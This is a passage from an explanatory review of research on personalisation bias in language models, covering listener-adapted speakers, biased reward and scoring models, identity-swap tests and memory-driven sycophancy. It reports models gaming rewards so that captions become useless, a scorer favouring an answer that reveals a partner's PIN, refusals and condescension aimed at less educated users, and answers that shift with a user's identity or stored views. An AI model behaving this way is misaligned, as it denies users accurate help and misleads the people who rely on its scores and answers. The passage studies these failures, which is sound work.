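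This is weak evidence against the hope that adaptation narrows the gap between listeners, because the listeners with little data weren't badly served to begin with. Given human descriptions of its own domain, the appliances listener did as well as the outdoor listener, which had almost four times as much data. Before adaptation, the vehicles listener did worst, scoring 42% on familiar pictures. Adaptation raised its score to 64%, but all the others improved too, so the gap between the best-served and worst-served listeners only shrank from 15.1 points to 14.4.

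### A reward for keeping one listener in the dark

Singh and colleagues trained a speaker to be understood by one listener and misunderstood by another. In the clearest version, the second listener saw every picture in black and white. At the start of training the speaker captioned a picture of clothing as "the yellow jacket with a black hood", and by the end its caption was just "yellow". The share of captions with a colour word rose from 56% to 100%, while the share that named the right garment fell from 44% to zero. With ordinary photographs, the share with a colour word rose from 3% to 99%, and the caption for a picture of a cyclist became "a red and white".

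The change was so extreme because words that both listeners understood earned the speaker no reward, so training did not reinforce them. When Singh and colleagues removed the second listener and rewarded the speaker just for being understood, captions of clothing mentioned both colours and garments more often, and captions of ordinary photographs never switched to colours. Most personalised systems are closer to this version, because they aren't rewarded for confusing everyone except the user. In the two-listener version, both listeners, including the intended one, ended up far less accurate on ordinary photographs than they had been at the start.

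In another variation, the speaker earned points for the gap between the two listeners' match scores, and the listeners no longer had to choose among pictures. The speaker then tended to name the same colour whatever the picture showed. A score can evidently rise while the caption becomes useless, a concern for any system that adapts to a scoring model.

The speaker also developed an unintended bias toward the word "red", which came from its training pictures rather than from the listener. When the researchers moved it to ordinary photographs without further training, it used "red" in nearly twice as many captions as a speaker trained on those photographs, sometimes for pictures that weren't red. The clothes in the training pictures came in eight colours whose average was slightly reddish, and the researchers suspected this was the cause. The bias weakened when they trained with 360 evenly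 spaced hues.

Singh and colleagues didn't measure social bias either, and they never tested their proposal to penalise the speaker whenever a biased listener understands it. The penalty might work well for the woman doctor. The biased listener easily identifies her from "the nurse", so that phrase loses points, while "the doctor" gains points if an unbiased listener understands it. A male doctor is more of a problem because both listeners understand "the doctor". The accurate phrase therefore gains no points, and the speaker may choose an odder one, much as it stopped naming garments. The method also requires a listener whose bias the developers already know about.

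### Training a captioner to please a biased scorer

The closest thing to a measured test of the warning is *Gender Biases in Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Image Captioning* (2023). Qiu, Dou and colleagues trained a captioning model to score highly on CLIPScore, a program that rates how well a caption fits a picture.

The researchers first measured the bias of CLIPScore itself. They collected 92,049 pictures of men and women in 88 professions, engaged in 52 activities or shown with 39 objects, and wrote two captions for each that differed only in gender. For one picture of a male nurse, CLIPScore gave the correct caption 0.67 and "a woman who is a nurse" 0.71. The researchers called a profession, activity or object biased if CLIPScore rated the correct caption higher significantly more often for one gender than the other. By that definition, 54.86% of the concepts were biased.

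This definition describes uneven accuracy, which is not quite the same as stereotyping. In line with stereotypes, CLIPScore was more accurate with men for "miner" and with women for "makeup artist". But it was also more accurate with women for "surgeon", "soldier" and "cigar", and with men for "hugging" and "perfume".

The captioning model had already learned from ten million captioned pictures. In the extra training, it wrote five captions per picture, CLIPScore rated them, and the model was updated to make the highly rated ones more likely. Qiu and colleagues then counted how often the model got the person's gender wrong, both on their own pictures and on COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. On COCO they also tried CIDEr, which rewards a caption for sharing words and phrases with captions that people wrote for the same picture.

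| Test pictures | Reward | Gender errors before | Gender errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own | CLIPScore | 6.3% | 6.8% |
| COCO | CLIPScore | 1.4% | 1.6% |
| COCO | CIDEr | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| COCO | CLIPScore plus CIDEr | 1.4% | 1.3% |

On their own pictures, the share of concepts for which the captioning model made significantly more errors with one gender also rose, from 58.6% to 61.3%.

The effect is real but small, at five more wrong genders per thousand captions and about five more biased concepts out of nearly 180. The COCO figures are too close together to support a firm conclusion. Qiu and colleagues call the rise from 1.4% to 1.6% significant in their text, but their results table doesn't mark it as such, and the confidence intervals (0.92% to 1.88% before, 1.12% to 2.08% after) mostly overlap. The fall to 1.2% with CIDEr is no larger. Training also made only a single pass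 through their own pictures, so the experiment can't show how far the errors would climb with more training.

Qiu and colleagues say that the training amplifies bias, and in one sense it did, because the captioning model ended up more biased than it was by default. But they did not measure the skew in the scorer's data, so their results don't show whether the training amplified that skew. The captioning model's 61.3% is not comparable with CLIPScore's 54.86%, because CLIPScore had to choose between two ready-made captions, while the captioning model wrote its own and could leave gender out. The captioning model was also already above 54.86% before it was trained with CLIPScore as a reward.

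The more natural reading is that the captioning model inherited CLIPScore's bias, though this is a little uncertain. If so, its new errors should fall on the concepts that CLIPScore gets wrong, and in the same direction, but the totals don't show whether they do. A comparison with another reward would also help, but that exists only for COCO, where the differences are small.

### Outvoting the bias

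Qiu and colleagues propose adding the two scores as a remedy. In their test with paired captions, the combined score was not biased on any of the concepts, and it agreed with human ratings of captions better than either score did alone.

CIDEr works by outweighing CLIPScore. For the man who is a nurse, CLIPScore favors the incorrect caption by 0.04, but CIDEr gives the correct caption 7.00 and the incorrect one 3.00. CIDEr is reliable here because the researchers gave it a reference caption with the correct gender, so a wrong gender always lowers the score. If the reference writers had called women doctors nurses, CIDEr would have given higher scores to captions that did the same.

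A personalised chatbot rarely has such a reference. When someone asks for advice about a career or an illness, there is no list of approved answers that a program could check the reply against.

CLIPScore would also be a poor tool for detecting the problem. Qiu and colleagues used a simple rule to correct the genders in the captioning model's output. The corrected and uncorrected captions had the same average CLIPScore, 66.2, and the uncorrected version scored higher in 53.7% of cases.

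### Pushing the score much further

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, studied a method for image generators that closely resembles the loop of Takmaz and colleagues. An image generator starts from random noise. The method leaves the generator unchanged and repeatedly adjusts the noise so that a scoring model rates the picture more highly. The scoring models are meant to judge the picture's quality or how well it fits the request.

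The researchers looked for noise that produced, for example, an Asian woman when the request was only for a photo of a doctor. They then ran the loop and used a classifier to identify the apparent race of the person in the resulting image. Among people who had not looked White at the start, 89.2% looked White at the end with a scoring model called HPS, 76.1% with ImageReward, and 36.2% with CLIP, the model behind CLIPScore. The vast majority of people who looked White at the start still did at the end. With a fourth scoring model, PickScore, the share of sexualised pictures rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

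When Abdel Magid and colleagues ran the loop in reverse, to lower the score, people kept their apparent race more often. The direction of the adjustment therefore seems to matter. This weakens the objection that the starting noise was unusual and almost any adjustment would have pushed the pictures back towards the default. Image generators do produce few such people by default. The classifier is a weaker point, because it was itself built on CLIP.

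These changes are much larger than the half a percentage point that Qiu and colleagues found, probably because brief training only makes well-rated captions somewhat more likely, while the noise loop keeps raising each picture's score as far as it can. HPS and ImageReward fairly consistently rank White people highest, even when the request describes someone as dishonest. The result fits what the mathematical models predict for a speaker that always chooses the best-scoring option. It looks like amplification, although Abdel Magid and colleagues did not measure how skewed the human ratings used to train the scoring models were. Their experiment does measure social bias, but in pictures, and text may not shift by the same amount.

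### Scoring models for text

Scoring models for text are biased too, but less uniformly. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) finds that leading scoring models give higher scores to text that goes against stereotypes of race and religion, but also to text that follows stereotypes of gender and profession. These biases can nearly cancel out in an average, making a scoring model look neutral. A chatbot that adapts to such a model could become less stereotyped about religion and more stereotyped about gender in the same round of training.

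Scoring models can also be less accurate on some users' dialects. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 scoring models on African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The researchers used software to translate 1,843 questions and their answers, one better and one worse for each question, into the dialect. On average, the models picked the better answer about 4 percentage points less often than with the original text, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

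In one of the worrying failures, a scoring model favoured an answer that supplied a number in response to "What my partner iPhone PIN?" The same model correctly favoured a refusal when the question was in mainstream English.

Mire and colleagues also compared the same answer in African American Language and in mainstream English. All 17 scoring models gave the mainstream version higher marks, even when the question was in African American Language. This result weakens the hope that adaptation will help speakers of minority dialects, because training a chatbot on these scores would adapt it to the scoring model and move it away from the way the user writes.

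But the software translation may partly explain the preference for mainstream English. Reviewers had rated the naturalness of text from one of the two translation tools at only 3 out of 5, and a scoring model might give lower scores to unnatural English in any dialect. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts written by people, the preference mostly disappeared. Six scoring models gave higher scores to mainstream English, nine gave higher scores to African American Language, and two showed no significant difference. Those texts were mainly social media posts with no question attached, so they are not an ideal test either. The loss of accuracy is probably the more reliable finding, though it also comes from translated text.

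Both studies measured biases in the scoring models. A chatbot trained on the scores could inherit these biases, but neither study trained one to test whether it would.

### An imagined listener that reduces stereotypes

A listener can also make a speaker's text less stereotyped. Besides their work on toxic text, Wang and Demberg used their imagined listener to classify whether a text discriminates against people, and made GPT-2 large more likely to choose words that this listener would classify as fair. They tested the result on pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, such as whether mom or dad spent all day cooking for Thanksgiving. An unbiased model should assign a higher probability to the stereotyped sentence in about 50% of pairs.

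The share fell from 67% to 52% for occupation and from 59% to 53% for gender. Across the nine kinds of bias in the test, the average distance from 50% fell from 12.6 points to 6.6. Only the changes for race and occupation were statistically significant compared with the unmodified model.

The method made nationality bias worse. GPT-2 large went from 48%, close to neutral, to 38%, which leans clearly against the stereotype. The imagined listener shifts the output in one direction, and nothing stops the shift at neutral. A developer who wanted neutral output would have to measure each kind of bias separately and set the strength of the shift to match.

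This experiment did measure social bias, and it suggests that the listener's standards affect bias more than adaptation itself does. Wang and Demberg chose a listener that objects to discrimination, but a system that adapts to its users can't choose its listeners.

### Whether large models adapt of their own accord

The speakers described so far all had special mechanisms or training to make them adapt to the listener. An ordinary chatbot can pick up a listener's biases only if it adapts too.

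In *Efficient Audience Design in LLMs*, Ryskin, Gawel and colleagues asked GPT-4o, GPT-4-turbo and Gemini 1.5 to describe pictures of landmarks in New York and San Francisco. The request came either from someone who lived and worked in the city or from someone in an isolated region who had never been abroad. All three models wrote longer descriptions for the outsider; GPT-4-turbo wrote 165 words, compared with 126 for the local. The models also used fewer proper names for the outsider, as people do in similar experiments.

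The effect depended on the task. When the user wanted enough detail to draw the scene, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 no longer wrote noticeably more for the outsider. In conversations of several turns, GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo used fewer words as they went on, as people do once they have agreed on names for things. But the user's messages were also getting shorter, and when Ryskin and colleagues kept their length constant, the models' shortening weakened or even reversed. Some of the models' apparent consideration for the listener therefore seems to be imitation of the listener's style.

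These experiments did not measure social bias, and their listener had no data for a model to copy. The models had one sentence about the user and assumed the rest, which is also how stereotypes about a listener arise.

Other work suggests that models often fail to use what they can work out about a listener. In an example from *COSTOM* (Li, Shi and Deng, 2026), a model correctly infers that its negotiating partner wants firewood but then offers water. It makes a suitable offer only when the prompt tells it to consider what the partner is thinking. The inferences were also unreliable. In one set of negotiations, an unmodified 8-billion-parameter Llama model identified the first negotiator's wishes about 40% of the time. Li and colleagues found that information about the partner's wishes and beliefs was easiest to read from the early layers of the network, and they improved the dialogue by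 adjusting those layers. These models are small, so the results may not hold for the much stronger ones now in use.

*Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze* (2026) reports that models that describe pictures tend to include needless detail and often still fail to single out the right picture. Its remedy is to train them with another model that predicts where a human listener would look while reading the description. This worked better than rewarding them only when the listener chose the right picture.

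If large models adapt poorly by default, they may also pick up less bias from their listeners than the 2023 warning implies, at least until developers train them to adapt better. *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) uses natural human conversations to train a model to settle on shorthand with its partner, so that a long description becomes a short name after a few rounds. Neither project set out to measure social bias, though shorthand is an obvious place to look for it because a convenient label for a person is often a stereotype. The listener in the shorthand tests was also GPT-4 rather than a person, so a label passes if GPT-4 can tell what it refers to, whether or not the person it describes would accept it.

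## Experiments that change only who the user is said to be

In the landmark experiment by Ryskin and colleagues, a single sentence about the user made a model write more for an outsider than for a local. That adjustment was helpful. To look for harmful ones, researchers use counterfactual tests, in which they ask a model the same question several times, change only the information about the user, and compare the answers. These tests work best with questions that have the same right answer for everybody, such as which kind of bomb releases the most heat. If the model answers a professor but refuses a fisherman, it shows personalisation bias, meaning that a trait irrelevant to the task has changed the quality, safety or content of the response.

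Researchers call the added information a cue. It can be a label, such as "I am Hindu", or a hint, such as a first name, a dialect, a favourite food or an earlier conversation about something else. Researchers can easily swap a label without changing the rest of the prompt, but few people introduce themselves that way before asking an unrelated question. Earlier conversations are more natural, but any two differ in much more than their writers' identities.

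### Labels and biographies

Vijjini, Basu Roy Chowdhury and Chaturvedi (2024), in *Exploring Safety-Utility Trade-Offs in Personalized Language Models*, proposed the term "personalization bias" and tested models with 31 user identities, covering disability, religion, race, gender, politics, age and sexuality. They first had to find a wording that models didn't misread. When the instructions consisted only of "I am" and the identity, models took the user's identity as their own in 76.9% of checks, which the researchers called leakage. Starting the instructions with "You are a helpful assistant" removed the problem.

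They measured usefulness by accuracy on general knowledge, arithmetic and programming questions, and safety by how often the model declined a harmful request. Their bias score is the typical distance of an identity from the average:

PB = √(average over identities of ‖f(u) − μ‖²)

Here f(u) is the model's usefulness and safety scores for identity u, and μ is the mean over all identities. Open models scored between 1.63 and 4.76 points. The score doesn't show which users are worse off, and random variation between runs also raises it, because the score is a distance and can't be negative.

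Stating the user's identity made GPT-3.5 less accurate and GPT-4o more accurate. Describing the user as a minor typically made models decline harmful requests more often, while describing the user as non-binary tended to make them decline less often. Some of this is reasonable, since one of the requests was for a dirty joke, which is unsuitable for a minor. Other changes were absurd. One model attempted a math problem about the profit on a renovated house when told nothing about the user, but objected that the same question promoted illegal activity when told the user was Muslim.

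Vijjini and colleagues also compared models at different stages of training. The spread in accuracy between identities grew most when developers taught a model to follow instructions, for instance from 1.54 to 2.21 points. It shrank slightly after they trained the model further on people's preferences. But models do poorly on such questions before they learn to follow instructions, which may have left less room for accuracy to fall.

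In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put a short biography, instead of a label, before each multiple-choice question. The questions came from science exams or tested common misconceptions. In one comparison, the four biographies differed only in education and country. The table gives the percentage of science questions each model got right.

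| User's biography | Claude Opus | GPT-4 | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.6 | 96.2 | 88.7 |
| American, highly educated | 94.1 | 95.4 | 67.4 |
| Iranian, highly educated | 94.8 | 96.0 | 77.0 |
| American, less educated | 91.7 | 96.2 | 74.3 |
| Iranian, less educated | 69.3 | 95.4 | 66.0 |

Claude did far worse for the less educated Iranian, while GPT-4 hardly changed. Refusals count as failures here and explain part of Claude's drop. Across the main experiments, Claude refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% when there was no biography. It told a Russian villager that it wasn't comfortable discussing bombs, although it had answered the same exam question without a biography.

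Llama 3's results are harder to interpret. Its accuracy fell with all four biographies, and fell almost as much for the highly educated American as for the less educated Iranian. But with another set of biographies, adapted from the web pages of real doctoral students, Llama 3 answered 89% to 90% of the science questions correctly for highly educated Americans. The wording of the biography seems to have mattered more than the education it described.

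Poole-Dayan and colleagues also read Claude's refusals and found condescending or mocking language in 43.74% of those to less educated users, against less than 1% of those to highly educated ones. In some of these replies, Claude may have mistakenly taken on the user's persona. One was written in the voice of a country boy who was better at car repair than biology, which was the user's life story, and the experiment's instructions never told the model that it was an assistant. A real user would find such a reply just as insulting, but a developer would need to fix it differently. The researchers also acknowledge that their invented biographies were caricatures, which may have exaggerated the results.

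Developers have since replaced all of these models, but newer ones still show the problem, though usually on a small scale. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation*, tested 18 identities on Llama 3.3 70B, gpt-oss-20B and Qwen3-8B, using four sets of questions. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and test, the average distance from the mean was below one percentage point. The clearest exception was gpt-oss-20B on difficult general knowledge, at 4.5 points.

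For non-native speakers, the closest recent work varies the user's writing and includes no biography. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) made 190,911 variants of real requests for help with writing, ranging from fluent to far from fluent, and gave them to 34 open-weight models. Response quality differed substantially between the most and least fluent requests. The models mirrored the user's vocabulary and rhetoric but didn't copy spelling mistakes. This looks like inheritance, because the difference came from the user's text and not from a statement about who the user was.

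### Identity inferred from hints

Kantharuban, Milbauer and colleagues (*Stereotype or Personalization?*, 2024) had seven chatbots recommend universities, or neighbourhoods in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago. In about 120,000 invented requests, the user stated a race, mentioned something associated with a race, wrote in a dialect, or gave no cue. The researchers then looked up what share of the people at each recommended place were of the user's race.

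With no cue, the neighbourhoods that Claude 3.5 Sonnet recommended were on average 12.5% Black. A statement such as "keep in mind, I am Black" raised that share markedly, which may well be what the user wanted. Hints about the user's race had a smaller but consistent effect, even though the user hadn't asked the model to consider race. Dialect alone changed the recommended places very little, but it did change the reasons models gave. They stressed lenient admissions to Hispanic applicants and part-time work to Black applicants with similar grades and the same worries about cost.

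The researchers chose their hints by asking each model what it associated with each race, then trimming the lists by hand. The models were therefore likely to react to these hints, and an ordinary user's remarks may reveal less about their race.

After each recommendation, Kantharuban and colleagues asked the model whether race had influenced it. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet acknowledged an influence, the neighbourhoods it had recommended to Black users averaged 36.5% Black. When it denied any influence, they still averaged 17.1%, well above the 12.5% with no cue. The researchers report this pattern for non-White users in every model, but its size varied a lot. For GPT-4o Mini's university recommendations to Black users, the averages were nearly identical, at 11.18% after a denial and 11.17% with no cue.

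*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 scripted conversations to test whether three small models infer a user's identity without mentioning it. In some conversations, the user asked for advice about six things stereotypically associated with one group, such as miso soup or clothing design. The researchers used probes, the same kind of simple classifier that Takmaz and colleagues used, to read the user's apparent identity from the model's internal state.

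The probe labelled the user Asian in 98.8% of cases for Gemma 2 9B after a conversation full of stereotypically Asian interests, compared with 7.4% after a neutral one. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The models almost never named the stereotyped group when the user asked directly about their own race. But when a user asked Llama for a story about a festival "from my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

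Stating an identity reduced these guesses but did not always prevent them. When users gave their gender and then mentioned hobbies associated with another gender, the probe read the wrong gender from Llama's internal state up to 38.6% of the time. Only Gemma's visible answers changed consistently, with the share that mentioned the stereotyped gender rising by 7.8 to 26.3 percentage points. Probe results are evidently a poor guide to how much the user will notice. The test conversations also packed in six stereotypes in a row, which few real users would do.

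In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) took 8,011 real chats between 1,396 people and various chatbots. They followed each chat with an unrelated question about medicine, law, government benefits, pay or a politically charged fact. A doctor had checked that the medical advice shouldn't depend on who was asking. In some of these areas, Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B answered more than half of the questions significantly differently for Black and White users, or for women and men.

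A statistically significant difference can still be small, and the largest average gap in recommended starting salaries was just over $400. The researchers had also picked the medical and legal questions that each model was least sure about, whose answers are easiest to change. Chance alone would make about one question in twenty look significant, which is far fewer than half.

Older users were less likely to be told to see a doctor and received lower salary suggestions. They also got more conservative answers to factual questions, such as whether climate change is making extreme weather more frequent. Both models gave Black users more conservative answers than White users. The vast majority of the Black participants came from Africa, which may explain why this pattern doesn't match the politics of Black Americans, who mostly vote Democratic.

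We can't tell from this experiment whether these shifts came from stereotypes. Many of the chats were written by people who had been asked to discuss their values or a controversial topic. If an older user had just argued for a conservative position, the model may have followed the argument and ignored the user's age. Kearney and colleagues adjusted for the type of conversation but not for what people said in it, so the model may have stereotyped some users and repeated other users' own views back to them.

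### Users who state their politics

A political label, unlike a gender or an age, describes some of the user's beliefs. *Framing the Narrative* (2026) tested ten models on ten political topics in three countries. The models' stances shifted with the user's stated ideology and with politically loaded terms and premises in the question. The paper calls this "ideological mimicry".

Models may shift more for some users than for others. *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes* (Mochizuki and Noguchi, 2026) summarises work by Törnberg and colleagues in which models leaned towards the opposition party by default. They moved a long way towards the ruling party for conservative users, but only slightly further towards the opposition for progressive users. A model that already leans towards a user's views needs to move less to match them, so two equally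 partisan users can see very different amounts of adaptation.

*User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) separates the user's ideology from the position the user defends. In its simulated debates, a left-wing user might argue for a conservative position and a right-wing user for a progressive one. The paper reports, as percentages, how far the models had adopted the user's position by the end.

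| Position the user defended | Left-wing user | Radical-right user |
|---|---|---|
| Progressive | 80.1% | 45.9% |
| Conservative | 37.0% | 10.8% |

Radical-right users were much less successful than left-wing users at arguing for conservative positions, though they should have been the most successful if the models simply mirrored users' ideology. However, each kind of user gave reasons typical of their ideology, so the models may have responded to the arguments more than to the person. Users presented as experts were also more persuasive than those presented as having little competence, especially when they defended conservative positions.

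The debate results may be compatible with *Framing the Narrative*, because a model might lean towards a user's politics when answering a question and still resist that user in an argument. But the results do mean that nobody can predict the direction of a model's response from the user's political label alone.

Mochizuki and Noguchi gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash political profiles of the user and collected 3,861 answers about American and Japanese parties, all with web search on. The profiles had little influence on what kinds of publishers the models cited or how closely the answers followed those sources. That is reassuring about the sources, but two answers can use the same sources and still stress different things.

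### The same group, different cues

Two large comparisons in 2026 cast doubt on how much any single counterfactual test can show. A researcher who compares "Tyrone" with a typically White name usually wants to learn how a model treats Black and White users. Using the names this way assumes that a name, a dialect and a label would all give roughly the same result.

Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) tested that assumption in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, using 14.8 million prompts with medical, legal and salary questions based on those of Kearney and colleagues. They signalled race and gender through labels, names and past conversations, and race also through dialect. For each question, they measured how far each cue shifted the answer from the one given with no cue, then checked whether the shifts matched across cues.

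The shifts depended more on whether the prompt contained a name or a label than on which race it indicated. Shifts for Black and White users correlated at about 0.98 when the prompts used the same kind of cue, while shifts from different cues for the same race correlated at about 0.66.

Changing the cue could even reverse the result. Tonneau and colleagues tested nine combinations of task and model, with GPT-5.2 among the models. In eight, one cue produced a clear racial gap in one direction and another cue produced a clear gap in the opposite direction. Gender gaps also reversed in eight. An experiment with only one cue would have contradicted the majority of cues about 32% of the time for race and 23% for gender, and the majority could itself be wrong.

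One reason is that models often don't recognise what a cue is supposed to signal. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified 99.3% of the users with a "Black" label. It identified between 8.6% and 35.6% from names, depending on the list, 9.7% from African American Language, and fewer than 2% from past conversations.

Cues also change the prompt in other ways. A past conversation makes it longer, and a dialect changes its grammar. OLMo 2 never guessed that a user was Black from African American Language, yet its answers to those prompts differed from its answers to standard English by 4% to 8%, and the group favoured varied by task. The wording must have affected the answers without any measurable guess about race. Users who write in African American Language still get different answers, but it would be a mistake to attribute the difference to a belief about Black people.

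*One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six cues to a user's identity across seven models. It tested for differences by age, gender and race in eight kinds of task, giving 24 combinations. A label in the user's own message produced significant differences in 20 of them, a real past conversation in nine, and a name in the system's instructions in one. Another cue produced differences between the same groups in only two of the nine combinations where real conversations made a difference.

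Weeber and colleagues conclude that tests using explicit cues may overestimate the effect of identity in ordinary use. Even the nine may be too many, because they used only five conversations per group and didn't control the topics. A conversation about tax law could shift the model's next answer regardless of who the user was.

Their other main result, correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between cues, only appears to contradict Tonneau and colleagues. These correlations are between the answers themselves, which agree across cues simply because the questions are the same. Most models, for example, will advise anyone with crushing chest pain to see a doctor. Tonneau and colleagues removed that agreement by measuring only how far each answer moved.

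Earlier findings about older users reversed in a study that stated the user's age. Using real conversations, Kearney and colleagues found that older people got lower salary suggestions and less encouragement to see a doctor. Weeber and colleagues drew on the same collection of questions but stated the user's age. In their study, older users got salary suggestions up to $5,000 higher, and the models advised them to seek medical attention over 10 percentage points more often. The two projects used different models, so stating the age may not explain the whole reversal. Either study read alone could give the wrong idea of how chatbots treat older people.

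The 2024 experiments with labels and biographies still show that stating an identity can change an answer that should stay the same, but they are weak evidence of how often this happens to users who never state one. They may be more relevant to a chatbot with memory, whose stored notes could contain such a label. The weak effect of names also matters because OpenAI's study of bias in ChatGPT relies on names.

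### A group's pattern and one person's data

A test that changes only the user's label reveals the model's assumptions about a group. The 2023 warning was about the listener's own data, which may be quite different from those assumptions.

Kantharuban and colleagues come closest to measuring whether models exaggerate a group's pattern. They compared the neighbourhoods that models recommended to users who stated their race with the neighbourhoods where people of that race live. Every model's recommendations were less varied than the real pattern. At the extreme, the neighbourhoods Llama 3.1 70B recommended to Black users were home to only 7.8% of the three cities' Black residents, while those Gemini 1.5 Pro recommended were home to more than half.

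This resembles the film recommender that suggests only romances to someone whose viewing history is 70% romance, except that the census describes a population rather than one person. A particular Black user may prefer any of the neighbourhoods that Llama left out. The result can't show whether the model would also exaggerate that user's own preferences if it had data on them.

A stereotype can also counteract the skew in a listener's data. If a model associates old age with conservative views, it may give an 80-year-old with a long record of left-wing messages a less one-sided answer than her history alone would produce. Researchers who changed only her age would correctly call this bias, and researchers who measured her history would correctly call it a reduction in skew. To predict the answer she gets, a researcher needs to know how the model weighs her age against her messages, which tests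 that vary only her stated age can't measure.

### Taking the identity out of the question

If an irrelevant identity makes answers worse, a system can remove it before the model answers. Zhang and colleagues built a method that does this without retraining:

1. A program finds phrases that state an identity, and a language model judges whether removing each one would change the information needed for the answer.
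2. The system deletes or replaces the irrelevant phrases and answers the rewritten question.
3. If the developer wants a personal style, the system adjusts the wording for the user and checks that the meaning hasn't changed. If it has, the user gets the neutral answer.

For example, a user might mention being a high school student and then ask about the sign of the covenant for Jewish males. The method removes the mention of being a high school student and keeps "Jewish males". It sometimes fails, as when it removed "woman" from a question about what it means when a woman has short hair. Human reviewers agreed with 98.8% of the rewrites in a sample of 500 questions.

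Zhang and colleagues report that the first two steps reduced the differences between identities by an average of 77% compared with ordinary prompting, and by 45% compared with instructing the model to ignore identity. The 77% figure depends heavily on one large improvement, in which gpt-oss-20B's difference on difficult general knowledge fell from 4.48 points to 0.25. Counting all twelve combinations of model and test equally gives a reduction of about 69%. Most of the differences were below one point before these steps, so few users would notice the change.

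The method didn't make answers worse. On questions about common misconceptions, Llama 3.3 70B scored 80.5% with the rewritten questions and 80.3% when users stated no identity. By contrast, Vijjini and colleagues found that simple instructions often made the model less useful overall, although the best one cut their bias score for Llama 3.1 8B from 3.53 to 1.84.

To find out why identity lowers accuracy, Zhang and colleagues also trained probes to tell from Llama 3.3's internal state whether an answer was true. The probes were right 86% to 87% of the time whichever identity the user had stated, while the accuracy of the model's answers varied by up to 3.8 percentage points. They conclude that the identity leaves the model's knowledge intact but interferes with how it generates the answer. Claude's behaviour in the 2024 experiment fits this explanation, since it refused to give some users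 facts that it gave to others.

The evidence for this explanation is still limited. The probes covered one model and one set of questions, and they show that the information is present but not that the model would normally use it. The success of the rewriting method doesn't settle the matter either, because removing the identity would help whether the identity had disturbed the model's knowledge or only its choice of words.

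The method works only on identities that the user states, not on those implied by a dialect, a list of hobbies or a long chat history. Neplenbroek and colleagues tried to correct for such hints by adjusting the model's internal state. This worked well when the user had stated an identity and the adjustment reinforced it. When the user had not stated one, they steered the model towards having no information about the user, and its answers to indirect questions mentioned the stereotyped group even more often.

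Neutral answers have their own drawback when identity is relevant to what the user wants. Everyone should get the same answer to a science question, but when a user asks where to live, removing their race just brings back the default recommendations. Kantharuban and colleagues found that these were much the same as the ones White users got when they stated their race.

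## Experiments with stored user profiles and memories

A chatbot with memory may hold months of one person's opinions, worries and plans, not just a name or a label. This is much closer to the case Takmaz and colleagues had in mind. To test the effect of this stored material, researchers ask a model the same question with and without it.

### How stored material reaches the model

*Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical memory system. After each conversation, a program extracts short notes from it, such as "user is allergic to penicillin". When the user asks a new question, the program adds the relevant notes to the prompt, often as a list. A profile, by contrast, is a standing description of the user that accompanies every question.

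Retrieval usually works by topic. A program turns the question and each note into lists of numbers, q and h, and computes how closely they point in the same direction:

similarity = (q · h) / (‖q‖ × ‖h‖)

A value near 1 means that the two texts are about similar things, not that the note should affect the answer. The penicillin note should change an answer about antibiotics, while a note that the user distrusts vaccines shouldn't change an explanation of how vaccines work, yet both notes would score highly. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) therefore counts the use of memory as sycophancy only when a stored belief shapes an answer that calls for objective evidence. *PersistBench* (2026) uses the term more broadly, for answers that follow either the user's stored beliefs or attributes the model has inferred, so its definition mixes the listener's own biases with stereotypes about the listener.

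### PRISK and its four conditions

*Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* introduces PRISK, a test that separates the effect of a profile from that of memories. Each profile has ten entries, including age, gender, job, health, emotional state and a stated preference. The researchers drew some profiles from Reddit posts and generated others. The memories are invented conversations that touch on the topic of the question but don't help to answer it. In one case, a 28-year-old who works in the culinary arts asks about the causes of the French Revolution, and the memory records that she has been to Paris and enjoyed the food.

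The researchers checked 3,000 such cases by hand and tested 13 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen families. Each model answered with no information about the user, with the user's profile, with up to three retrieved memories, and with both the profile and memories. The test produces three scores from 0 to 100, and a lower score means that personalisation changed the answer more.

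| What a high score means | Nothing | Profile | Memories | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No irrelevant personal details in the answer | 99.9 | 50.9 | 95.4 | 54.0 |
| Most of the options useful to this user are included | 81.3 | 43.5 | 55.0 | 39.6 |
| The answer stays balanced despite the user's views | 86.9 | 30.9 | 67.3 | 25.3 |

The paper reports average degradations of 45.9% for irrelevant personalisation, 41.7% for narrowed options and 61.7% for sycophancy. These figures are drops in points from the table's first column (no user data) to its last (both kinds of data), not the share of answers that went wrong. The third differs slightly from the table because of rounding. For the first and third scores, a language model graded each answer from 1 to 5, and one grade is worth 25 points, so the average answer lost nearly two grades for irrelevant details and about two and a half for balance.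 The second score is the proportion of useful options the models named, which fell from 81.3% to about half that.

Most of the drop in the balance score came from the profile, which lowered it by 56 points on its own. Memories alone lowered it by almost 20, and the two together by less than 62. Memories had a larger effect on the range of options, which they lowered by 26 points on their own.

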